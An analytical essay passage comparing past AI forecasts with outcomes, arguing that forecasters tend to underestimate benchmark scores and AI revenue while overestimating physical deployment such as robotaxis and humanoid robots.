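Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The records partly support a stronger version of this idea, that forecasters underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate deployment.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Compared with the outcome |
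|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament on AI benchmarks | Capability | Far too low |
| LEAP on time horizons and mathematics | Capability | Too low |
| 2025 survey on five benchmarks | Capability | Two too low, two about right, one too high |
| AI 2027 on SWE-bench Verified | Capability | Too high |
| Musk on robotaxis and Optimus | Deployment and production | Far too high |
| Hinton on radiologists | Capability and jobs | Too high on jobs |
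| 2025 survey on AI revenue | Economic effect | Too low by nearly half |
| AI 2027 on revenue | Economic effect | Slightly too low for 2025, well below for 2026 |

The first half of the pattern holds best for broad panels and least well for AI enthusiasts. SWE-bench is an exception, since AI 2027 and the 2025 survey both predicted scores that were too high. The score was already above 70%, and progress often slows as a test nears its ceiling. Epoch AI notes that models had together solved 87% of the problems, but no single model had solved that many.

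The second half fails most clearly on revenue. Even people who expected superhuman AI within five years did not expect customers to spend so much so soon. But Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, outlined faster growth in AI revenue than the industry has achieved, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). A forecast for a given year can therefore be too low or too high, depending on how bold the forecaster was.

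Some forecasts about robots have been accurate or too cautious. At the end of 2025, forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Waymo One, the commercial ride-hailing* (2025) gave 83% to "6 or 7", which was correct, although a final forecast made close to the deadline is fairly easy. In May 2026 FutureSearch predicted that the first paid public ride in Waymo's new Ojai vehicle would take place on 1 October. It took place on 29 July, in Phoenix, where the state does not have to authorise fares. Morgan Stanley had to more than triple its forecast of humanoid shipments in China within a year. However, Waymo has almost certainly missed its own target of a million rides a week, and all of Musk's dates were too early.

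A better dividing line may be what has to happen before the number can rise. Customers can double their spending on an AI service in an afternoon, and a factory can ship more humanoids as soon as a laboratory or a state-owned company orders them. Robotaxis in a new city, however, need permits, depots and a safety record. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects regulation to slow robotaxis city by city, and Waymo's nine-month wait for a larger territory in California is that kind of delay.

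LEAP's forecast for AI at work will test this idea. The experts expect AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from a baseline of 4.1%. Workers can start using a chatbot without a permit, but using it for a large part of the job requires changing how they work. The share was 5.3% in August 2026, no higher than a year earlier, so it will have to grow much faster for the forecast to come true.

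A forecaster's record over one or two years may reveal little about the long-range questions that matter most. In the 2022 tournament, people who had been more accurate on the resolved questions did not consistently differ from the others in their view of the risks by 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It also shows that long-range forecasts are unstable. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year, to 2047. The same survey put the full automation of labour at 2116. Full automation also requires employers to use the machines, but few respondents can have had strong evidence for a 69-year gap between the two dates.
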